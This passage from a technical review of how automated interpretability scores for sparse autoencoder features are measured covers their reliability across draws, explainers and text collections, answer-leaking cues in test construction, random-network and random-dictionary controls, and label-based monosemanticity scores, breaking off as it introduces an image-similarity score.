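Two detection scores can measure different things if the judge saw different passages. EleutherAI, the research group to which most of Paulo's team belongs, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that the judge reads 100 activating passages, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". It also reads 100 non-activating passages. These are either random, in which case one of them happens to contain "stop", or chosen to be similar, in which case all of them contain "stop" after some other word. If the judge applies each description perfectly, the balanced accuracies are:

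| Description | With random negatives | With similar negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random negatives, a description that fails to capture what the feature represents scores almost perfectly and beats one that is mostly right. With similar negatives, the mostly right description scores higher. Paulo and colleagues used random negatives, and note that these cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context. They suggest using other features with similar directions to find counterexamples, and report that many existing descriptions do not distinguish between such features.

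This problem is worse for rare features. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, and a judge marks every activating passage and 10 percent of the others as fitting the feature's description. The judge's balanced accuracy is 0.95. But in 1,000 ordinary passages it would mark about 101, and only one of those activates the feature. The feature fires on about 1 percent of the text that fits its description, so its sensitivity to the described concept is very low. Balanced accuracy is still high because it gives both kinds of passage equal weight, however rare one of them is.

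Scores also depend on which activating passages the judge sees. Paulo and colleagues drew ten from each tenth of a feature's activation range. Van der Ben and colleagues used only the ten strongest for detection, which makes the task easier and leaves out weak activations with a different meaning. The explainer's passages can also be chosen either way. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, descriptions based on the strongest activations were more concise and helped the judge reject non-activating passages, but they failed more often on weak activations. Showing the judge only the strongest activations would have hidden this weakness.

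Sampling the full range of activations does not always give a better description. One feature's strongest activations were on text about food, often leftovers, and a description based on them scored 0.89 on detection. Given passages from the whole range, the explainer instead wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. The feature was the same in both cases, so a low score can reflect a bad description rather than a bad feature.

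Token-level and passage-level scores for the same feature can also differ. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for verbs that link a subject to further information, such as "is" in some sentences. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognise the right kind of verb once it was marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because nearly every passage contains such a verb. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily tell marked links from other marked text, but could not predict which parts of a link would activate the feature.

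Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. A score's name does not always show whether it tests individual tokens or whole texts. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt printed in their paper, they ask the judge for one number per text.

### Descriptions that contain "or"

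An automated score measures how well a description predicts a feature, and a description can name more than one concept. Suppose a feature fires equally often on Korean text and academic citations. Given the description "Korean text or academic citations", a perfect judge would score 1.0 on detection, although the feature is polysemantic. Given only "Korean text", the judge would find half of the activating passages and score about 0.75 when tested against random non-activating passages. The median detection score in one of Paulo and colleagues' experiments was 0.74, so a typical score is compatible with a description that misses half of what a feature responds to.

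Paulo and colleagues found a real feature of this kind. Given its strongest activations, the explainer described it as representing buffers, things that separate or protect something. Given the full activation range, the explainer described it as responding to words for separation, such as "buffer" and "cushion", or to "buff" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. The longer description scored 0.93 on detection and the shorter one 0.74. A researcher who ranked features by their best score would therefore rank this one higher because its description included a second meaning. A simpler possibility, which neither description mentions, is that the feature responds mainly to the letters "buff". It would then have one meaning, based on spelling rather than sense.

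The explainer's instructions can discourage such descriptions. Paulo and colleagues instructed theirs to be concise and not to list possible interpretations, but it still produced the one about buffers and Buffy. Researchers can also score each alternative separately. If "Korean text" and "academic citations" each account for half of a feature's activations, the feature has two parts. Someone still has to decide whether the parts form one concept. "Commas or full stops" would split the same way, but many people would accept punctuation as one concept.

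A feature with one meaning can also score badly. OpenAI noted that a neuron might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. In other cases, the feature has a simple effect on the model's output, but the text that activates it is harder to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature fires wherever such words are likely to come next, so the text that activates it has no equally simple pattern, and its description scored only 0.6 on detection. The team therefore also scored descriptions of what features do to the output. Many features with low fuzzing scores were easier to describe this way.

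### Separating bad descriptions from bad features

A single low score does not show whether the description or the feature is at fault. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to tell these cases apart by combining purity with three other measures:

- Clarity tests whether the description is precise enough to produce activating text. A language model writes passages that fit it, and the researchers compare their activations with those of random passages. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the written passage activates the feature more strongly, clarity is |2*p* − 1|.
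- Responsiveness uses the same formula, but compares natural passages that the judge rated 2 with those it rated 0.
- Faithfulness tests the feature's effect on the output. The researchers set the feature to various strengths while the model writes, and count how often the concept appears. If it appears in a share *R*₀ of the texts with the feature off and in at most *R* with it on, faithfulness is (*R* − *R*₀)/(1 − *R*₀), or zero if the concept never becomes more common.

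Puri and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under his belt". Its description was just "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high because the natural passages that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts writes mostly about clothing. The feature is fine, but its description needs to be more precise. Another feature had low purity even though its description captured its main concept, which they took as a clear sign of polysemanticity. A third feature had low responsiveness and purity because its description was too broad.

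Whether SAE features or neurons appear more interpretable can depend on the measure. In a comparison on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features had higher average purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Puri and colleagues suggest that SAE features are more monosemantic but so specific that they are hard for the explainer to describe exactly. Features also had higher faithfulness (0.16 against 0.01), though this measure misses units that suppress a concept.

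Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer that other researchers had trained to achieve high simulation scores. The 10 percent with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

FADE allows the loophole with "or". Puri and colleagues state that a feature may represent several unrelated topics as long as its description covers all of them. If a feature responds to both Korean text and academic citations, its purity is low for "Korean text" but higher for "Korean text or academic citations". Low purity is therefore evidence of polysemanticity only if the description correctly names a single concept. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free text, uses the same four measures, so it has the same limit.

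### How closely model judges match people

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions on 700 passages. Raters chose one of four answers, ranging from "not related to the text" to a statement that the description captures the activation of the tokens. Fuzzing had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the average human rating, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. Two methods that use less compute had much lower correlations, 0.34 and 0.32. One measures how much a description helps a model predict the text, and the other measures how similar the description is to the text. With 81 descriptions, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Fuzzing may also have had an advantage because the highest human rating refers to tokens.

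In the 2026 user study in *C²R*, three annotators wrote their own descriptions before making predictions. Their predictions matched those of the judge, GPT-5-mini, 97.3 percent of the time, compared with the 52 percent expected if both had marked 40 percent of the passages at random. Yet the correlation between the features' scores from people and from the model was only 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators.

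The match rate and the correlation differ because the first measures agreement on individual predictions and the second measures agreement on feature scores. Each annotator made 450 predictions, 15 for each of 30 features, and differed from the model on about 12. A feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that were correct, so a single mismatch separates the annotator's score from the model's by 1/15, or 0.067. That gap is large compared with the differences between features, because average scores in the paper are around 0.9 and most features can differ by only one or two correct answers. If the scores typically vary by 0.06 around their average, 12 scattered mismatches are enough to reduce the correlation to about 0.75. If the sample had included many bad features and the scores had varied by 0.2, the same mismatches would have reduced it only to about 0.98.

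GPT-5-mini can stand in for an annotator when the task is to predict whether a described feature fires, but 15 predictions per feature are too few to rank good features reliably. Using more passages, and harder ones, would help. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 as the judge changed the average score of each SAE design by less than 0.01, and the two models' scores correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94. But even with a fixed judge, van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's score could change greatly depending on which passages were drawn for the explainer.

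## Testing whether an automated score reflects the feature

An automated score depends on the feature, but also on the passages, the models that write and judge the description, and the code that assembles the test. Researchers can measure how much these other influences matter by repeating the measurement under slightly different conditions, removing the description, or applying the procedure to an untrained network. A trustworthy score should change little when the measurement is repeated, and it should fall when the description is removed or the network is untrained.

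### Repeating the measurement

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested how well four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) hold up when researchers repeat them. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash was always the judge. In each experiment, they changed one part of the procedure:

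- the text collection, which was the Pile (the mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw, meaning which ten passages they picked at random from the 100 that activate a feature most (five draws)
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, using the original description and three paraphrases of it

A further experiment kept all of this fixed and compared three SAE designs: standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The team then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each of the five sources. For all four scores and both models, the choices of procedure together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia, the paper attributes 59 percent to the draw alone and less than 7 percent to the design. A table in its appendix gives 50 and 2 percent, which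 supports the same conclusion. Design mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11 percent (15 in the appendix) and the text collection for about half.

These percentages compare the sources with one another. To see whether individual features keep their scores, the team used the ICC, with repeated runs in place of raters. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

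| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on a description's wording, but a feature's simulation or purity score in one draw barely predicts its score in the next. Some of the disagreement between text collections could be real, because a feature may behave differently in computer code and in an encyclopedia. That explains the poor agreement between the Pile and C4 less well, since both contain general web text.

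One Pythia feature received almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so comparing the descriptions would not reveal this variation. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

### Why averages can hold while rankings change

The average scores looked much steadier. Across the four text collections, Pythia's features averaged between 0.57 and 0.71 on simulation and between 0.66 and 0.69 on detection. Across the five draws, the detection average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Yet when van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten features with the highest detection scores in each draw, any two lists shared fewer than one feature on average. After a change of wording, nine of the ten features stayed the same.

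Random errors largely cancel in an average but not in a ranking. In the draw experiment, detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.055 between features, and the ICC of 0.18 means that roughly four fifths of the variance was noise. Averaged over 250 features, noise of this size moves the mean by only about 0.003. But the top ten are mostly the features whose scores were raised most by error, which matters to anyone who uses scores to pick features for closer study. A feature that scores 0.10 above the average in one draw should score only about 0.02 above it in the next, because only 18 percent of the difference is likely to persist.

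The average simulation score varied widely between draws. Pythia's features averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. Chance acting independently on each feature cannot explain this, because it should move the average of about 240 features by only about 0.02. Apertus, a different model with different features, had similar averages of 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Ranking the draws by purity also gave the same order for both models. Something common to all features in a draw must have shifted their scores, perhaps the random seed that selected or ordered the passages. The large share of variance attributed to the draw may therefore come partly from how this experiment was set up, and the draw might matter less in another laboratory.

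Some of the ICCs may also be low because the features hardly differ. The detection test used ten activating and ten non-activating passages with yes-or-no answers, so a single answer changes the score by 0.05, which is nearly as much as the standard deviation between features. A longer test would probably have been more reliable. Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, so they differed little between features. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings at least as well as the other scores did, so its poor results here may be specific to this version of the test.

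The comparison with SAE design is also limited because the study covers only three designs, one layer per model and one judge. Each share of the variance also depends on how different the alternatives are, so including GitHub code raises the text collection's share and comparing three fairly similar SAEs lowers the share for design.

Designs can still differ even when the share is small. Under identical conditions on Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.60 on simulation and the standard one 0.76. With about 250 features each, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The two designs were almost equal on fuzzing and purity, though. If a change of draw or explainer shifts both designs' scores equally, it cancels out when one team tests them side by side, but not when scores from different papers are compared. A team that uses a single draw also cannot tell whether that draw favoured one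 design.

### A stability check and a reporting checklist

van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a stability check before interpreting a difference between scores. The cheapest version repeats the evaluation with several draws and changes nothing else. It passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of highest-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as chance would produce. If *A* and *B* are the top *k* features from two draws and *N* is the number of features tested, the overlap and its approximate value by chance are

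$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

Suppose a team tests 250 features and two top-ten lists share two of them. The lists contain 18 different features, so *J* is 2/18, or 0.11. By chance it would be 10/490, or 0.02, so the overlap is about 5.4 times the chance level and passes easily. Lists of this size pass even if they share an average of only 0.8 features. The threshold is therefore far too lenient for selecting individual features, and the number of shared features is easier to interpret than the ratio.

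The paper also asks authors to report five things:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- the number of activating passages and how they were chosen
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

Two useful items are missing: the judge, which the study never varied, and how the non-activating passages were chosen and prepared. Those decisions can make a test easy or hard, and can even give away the answers.

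### Removing the description

A score can be perfectly stable without depending on the description at all, because a flaw present in every run adds no variance. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such flaws in four public sets of test data. The main set comes from Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can browse features, their descriptions and past test results. Chen analysed 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small.

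The flaw is in how the code chooses which tokens to mark for the judge. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no activations, so the code instead marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30 percent threshold, so non-activating passages usually get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for activating passages.

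For example, suppose that a feature responds to round shapes, and that in each activating passage three tokens have activations of 8, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches 30 percent of the maximum, so these passages get one mark. The others get three, because three tokens were active:

| Passage, with marked tokens in bold | Marks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| a **round** table by the door | 1 | yes |
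| the **circular** path around our lake | 1 | yes |
| **she** sold **the** house **last** spring | 3 | no |
| **they** agreed **to** meet **after** lunch | 3 | no |

Anyone who answers "no" whenever there are three marks gets a perfect score, whether the description is about round shapes or Korean text.

On the real tests, a rule of this kind reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged them. The rule used the number of marks that non-activating passages carry, which Chen supplied and a judge would not know. A version without this information answers "no" to the passages with the most marks in a run. This version reached 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but had no clear advantage in a small set of 27 runs from Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, and an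 available version of the site's scoring code produced the same marks.

Other details of how the tests are built reveal the answers. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 Small are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token 91 percent of the time. Predicting activity only on the ninth token would give an average simulation score of 0.73. Newer software from EleutherAI always marks the 25th token of a 32-token non-activating passage, so answering "yes" whenever that token is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

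In OpenAI's simulation data from 2023, the five most strongly activating passages come first in each file. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages, so it could not have used it. The result shows only that 0.160 is a low score for this test.

A judge may also not use a cue that is available to it. Chen rebuilt the Neuronpedia tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. The scores of rules based only on the marks then fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original judges, changed by only 0.001. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had been 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage when its central token was unmarked. It may have relied on position, although such passages may also have been harder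 to judge. Chen could not test it on the rebuilt passages because Google had since retired it.

### What a score has to beat

Chen suggests two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a description. If *e* is the real description, *ẽ* is one taken from another feature, and *S* is the best score that any description-free rule achieves on the same passages, then

$$\mathrm{score}(e) > S \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{score}(\tilde{e}) \le S$$

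The first condition guards against tests that are easy to pass without the description. The second checks whether the judge needs the right description. A judge that relies on cues or on general knowledge of what features respond to will do almost as well with the wrong description.

To see whether a judge could meet this standard, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random positions, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its average simulation score was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. Always predicting activity on the central token scored 0.003, and predicting it at the best fixed position, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015.

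Read literally, whether the second condition is met depends on which of these rules is used, because 0.013 lies between their scores. The differences are too small to matter, so in practice the condition needs a margin of error. A rule given the true average activation of each passage, but not which tokens are active, is a harder comparison and scored 0.166. Jev did better, but its lead was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the paper.

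These results cast doubt on the level of published scores more than on their order. Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the scores on natural passages, and a test planned in advance did not show that the position cue had changed the ranking. But that test was weak. It detected no harm in any of the 200 trials in which Chen added a position cue for about half of 43 features. Removing the mark cues barely changed the difference between two dictionaries in one published comparison. Chen therefore does not claim that published orderings are wrong, but nobody has yet shown that they are reliable.

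### Replacing the trained network

A feature can be stable and correctly described but still have nothing to do with what the network learned. To test for this, researchers train an SAE on a network with random weights and score its features in the usual way. In 2023, automated scores clearly distinguished Bricken and colleagues' trained one-layer transformer from a version with shuffled weights, even though many of the shuffled version's features looked interpretable.

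Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on deeper networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs at many layers of each. A transformer begins by replacing every token with a vector, its embedding, which the later layers then process. The team compared the trained models with several altered versions:

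- the model as it was before training began
- a model with new random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with random embeddings or with the trained ones kept
- the trained model with a fresh random vector each time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice

Llama 3.1 70B described and judged 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Only the version with changing token vectors scored close to chance. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, which fits the earlier result from a one-layer network. The difference between model sizes suggests a control that works on a small model may fail on a larger one.

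Random networks can produce interpretable features because they preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose that a short list of numbers *z* records which concepts are present, with most entries zero, and that a matrix *D* gives each concept its direction. The input to a layer is then *x* = *Dz*, plus some noise. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}$$

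The directions change from *D* to *WD*, but the same few concepts are active on each input, so an SAE can still look for them. Real layers also apply non-linear functions. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks with such functions still produced sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. They leave open whether preserving or amplifying sparsity matters more in transformers.

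The version with changing token vectors supports this account. It keeps the trained weights of the later layers but destroys the link between a token and its vector, and its scores collapse. A fully random network is untrained but keeps that link, because each token still has one fixed vector.

The features of the trained and untrained models look different on inspection. At layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fires on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in passages about tennis coaches, running shoes and medical simulators. In the trained model, a feature at layer 8 fires on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

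Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here *p_t* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* across its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy tended to rise from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Features of random models tended to score worse as their entropy increased. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

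The version with changing token vectors had the highest entropy and the worst scores, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. Low entropy is not a defect either, because a feature for a single word can be perfectly monosemantic if the concept is the word. The "trainers" feature, for example, is polysemantic only if the concept has to be a meaning. The automated score may therefore be right about both networks, but it is not evidence that a network has learned abstract concepts.

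In reply to their own result, Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE on a random network may be correctly describing the simple computation the network performs. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In text, words for a concept tend to be rare, so sparse structure and meaning often coincide. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, need not be rare, and the network may have to learn it before an SAE can find it.

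### Randomising the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. The team trained three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions are random and never change
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions may move a limited distance from their random starting points
- a frozen encoder, in which a random projection of the model's activations determines when each feature fires

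For 200 features from each SAE on Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions and then judged 50 activating and 50 random non-activating passages. The paper's headline comparison is between SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder, the mildest of the three restrictions, which had an average accuracy of 0.87, and fully trained SAEs, which had 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7.

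The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction *r* is almost at right angles to any given concept's direction *t*. But training can still move the feature to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

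This vector has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and it meets the limit exactly. Its similarity to the concept's direction is 0.6, about 30 times what two random directions typically have. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a restricted direction has practically no chance of coming within the limit of a particular concept. That is true if the similarity has to reach 0.8, but the calculation does not rule out a partial match that is good enough to be useful.

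The soft-frozen version leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder controls when a feature fires, which is all a detection test measures. A good score with restricted decoder directions is therefore less surprising than it first appears. Consistent with this, the score fell sharply when the team made the firing random. On this reading, the test detects whether features fire in describable patterns but gives little evidence about whether their directions are the ones the model uses.

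The frozen encoder is the more informative control for monosemanticity. If about 30 percent of random projections can score above 0.7, then 0.7 is a weak standard for any single feature. Raters in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly found clear patterns in random directions in BERT. The non-activating passages were also random, which makes the test easy. Harder passages might have widened the gap between 0.87 and 0.90. The interpretability scores come from one training run of each SAE, so they do not show how much the gap would vary between runs.

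Korznikov and colleagues also ran two practical tests. The first measured whether a single feature can identify a concept, and fully trained SAEs did significantly better than restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons. The second measured whether editing features changes one fact without disturbing others, and fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 20 of 30. They present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

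The controls remove different things, so they support different conclusions:

| Control | What is random | What can still be learned or preserved | Automated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | the weights of a one-layer network | word identity and the SAE | clearly lower than for the trained network |
| Heap and colleagues, random weights | the weights of a deeper network | word identity and the SAE | similar in the largest model, lower in small ones |
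| Heap and colleagues, changing vectors | the vector for each occurrence of a word | the SAE | near chance |
| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | most of each feature's direction | when features fire | 0.87, compared with 0.90 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | when features fire | the directions used for rebuilding | above 0.7 for about 30 percent of features |

The random-weight control matters most for claims that an SAE has found learned concepts, because it shows what the text alone can produce. Average scores may hide a real difference between the trained and random-weight networks if both have many single-word features. Comparing features with similar token entropy would be more informative, as would reporting how many features in each network fire on a wide range of words and still have accurate descriptions.

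## Scores that need no written description

Much of the noise in automated scores comes from the written description, which can change with the explainer or the passages it reads. Several research groups have therefore tried to score features without a description. They instead define what counts as a concept using labelled examples, a second network that measures how similar two inputs are, the other features in the dictionary, or a reader who sees examples but doesn't have to put the pattern into words.

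### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start from texts that carry a label for whether a concept, such as toxicity, is present. They train a decision tree to predict the label from the feature activations. A decision tree applies thresholds one after another, each to a single feature, and it begins with the feature that best separates the two groups of texts. The score uses three kinds of accuracy:

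- *a*₀ is the accuracy of the best feature alone
- *a*₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining feature after the researchers remove the first one
- *A_i* is the accuracy of the original tree as it draws on more and more features

If both groups are the same size, guessing gives 0.5. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) for one concept is then

$$\mathrm{FMS} = a_0 \cdot \frac{L + G}{2}, \qquad L = 2(a_0 - a_1), \qquad G = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - a_0)$$

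*L* is high if no other single feature can replace the best one, and *G* is high if adding features barely improves the prediction. In the paper's example, a publicly released SAE for Llama 3 8B has *a*₀ = 0.75, *L* = 0.10 and *G* = 0.79. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.445, or about 0.33 (the paper reports 0.34, presumably from unrounded values). An *L* of 0.10 means the second-best feature is right 70 percent of the time, almost as often as the best.

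Härle and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on Llama 3 8B and tested them on toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. A standard SAE averaged 0.27, while a guided SAE, whose training ties one feature to each labelled concept, averaged 0.52. The standard SAE needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's best single feature. Both kept 2,048 features active at a time, far more than most SAEs do, so the 0.27 may not be typical of standard SAEs.

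Low scores are hard to interpret. If the features carried no information about a concept, *a*₀ and *a*₁ would both be 0.5 and adding features would not help. *L* would then be 0, *G* would be 1, and the score would be 0.25. The standard SAE scored only slightly more than that, although its best features were right 70 percent of the time.

A high FMS also shows only that a concept is confined to one feature. Despite the score's name, that feature may still represent other concepts. Suppose that a feature fires on all Korean text and all academic citations, that no other feature responds to Korean, and that 1 percent of the non-Korean test texts contain a citation. The feature identifies Korean text with 99.5 percent accuracy and scores about 0.99, despite its second meaning. Now suppose that a dictionary has two identical features that fire only on Korean text. Removing one changes nothing,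 so *L* is 0 and the score is only 0.5, although both features are perfectly monosemantic.

The result also depends on how broadly the labels define the concept. The score for toxicity improved less than those for the other concepts, from 0.26 to 0.37. Härle and colleagues suggest that splitting toxicity into narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity, might help.

### The Jensen-Shannon score

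Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use labels that sort texts or words into several classes, such as four topics of news article. For each unit, they estimate how its activations are distributed within each class and measure how far apart the distributions are. If *f_i* is the distribution for class *i*, *M* is the average of all *k* distributions and *H* is entropy in bits, the score is

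$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically in every class and 1 if its activation distributions for the classes do not overlap. A separate rule assigns a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one class.

This formula assumes an unusual definition of monosemanticity, under which a unit may respond to several concepts as long as it responds to each at a different strength. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1 on world news, 2 on sport, 3 on business and 4 on science would get a perfect score. Under all four working definitions discussed earlier, it would be polysemantic or, at best, doubtfully monosemantic.

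A feature that fires only on sport, always at the same strength, also scores 1, but only because of the special rule. If not firing on the other topics counts as an activation of zero, three of the feature's four distributions are identical, and the formula alone would give about 0.64.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B's neurons with two SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. On news topics, the average score rose from 0.37 for neurons to 0.65 and 0.71 for the SAEs. On emotions, it rose from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.45, and the order was the same on the other three datasets. Part of the gain may come from the special rule that gives a score of 1 to any feature that fires only once in the whole dataset, because wider dictionaries tend to have more rare features. Neurons are active on nearly every input, so the rule seldom applies to them.

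Separable distributions can still be useful. When the team tried to remove one concept from a model without harming others, methods that treated activations differently depending on their strength worked better on SAE features than on neurons in nearly every comparison. Switching whole units off worked better on SAE features in only 19 of 40 comparisons. These results support using the score to measure how well a unit's activation strength distinguishes between concepts, but not whether the unit has one meaning.

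### Changing one attribute of an image

A feature can match a label for the wrong reason. If most of the web-footed birds in a dataset are on water, a feature for water will predict webbed feet quite well. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test for this by changing only one attribute of an image.

The method first matches features to attributes that people have labelled, using the F1 score. In the terms used here, F1 combines specificity *P* and sensitivity *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is low if either is low. An attribute can also match a small group of features, which counts as firing when any of them fires. To build a group, the method picks the best feature, sets aside the images that feature covers, and looks for another that covers some of the rest. It stops when a new feature no longer improves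 F1 or the group reaches its maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

An image generator then edited photographs to make two sets of pairs. In one set, it changed an attribute of a bird, for example by making a solid belly striped. In the other, it removed an object from an everyday scene. Classifiers and human reviewers filtered the results, leaving 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The reviewers checked every pair of scenes but not every pair of birds, and a blind recheck suggested that roughly one in ten of the unreviewed bird edits was faulty.

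The resulting measure, called TAPAScore, is

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

Δ_add is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added attribute fires, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose that in 100 pairs a belly changes from solid to striped. The features for "striped" start firing in 60 pairs and stop in 5, so Δ_add is 0.55. The features for "solid" start in 10 and stop in 50, so Δ_rem is −0.40. The score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95 out of a possible 2. For the scenes, where objects only disappear, Δ_add is set to zero, so the maximum is 1.

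Features that match an attribute do not always respond to it. For TopK SAEs on birds, the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries apparently contained more features that only occur alongside an attribute. On the everyday scenes, the two scores were nearly uncorrelated across dictionaries when an attribute could match a group of features, and negatively correlated when it could match only one.

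Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with human-labelled concepts, which is broader than monosemanticity. One feature for "yellow" may belong to the groups for yellow heads, yellow crowns and yellow throats. A feature with a second, unlabelled meaning can also pass both tests, because it still responds correctly when the labelled attribute changes.

### Similarity measured by another network

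Labels exist for only a few concepts, so Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replace them with an image encoder. This is a network that turns each image into a vector, in such a way that similar images get similar vectors. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) assumes that a monosemantic feature fires on images that resemble one another:

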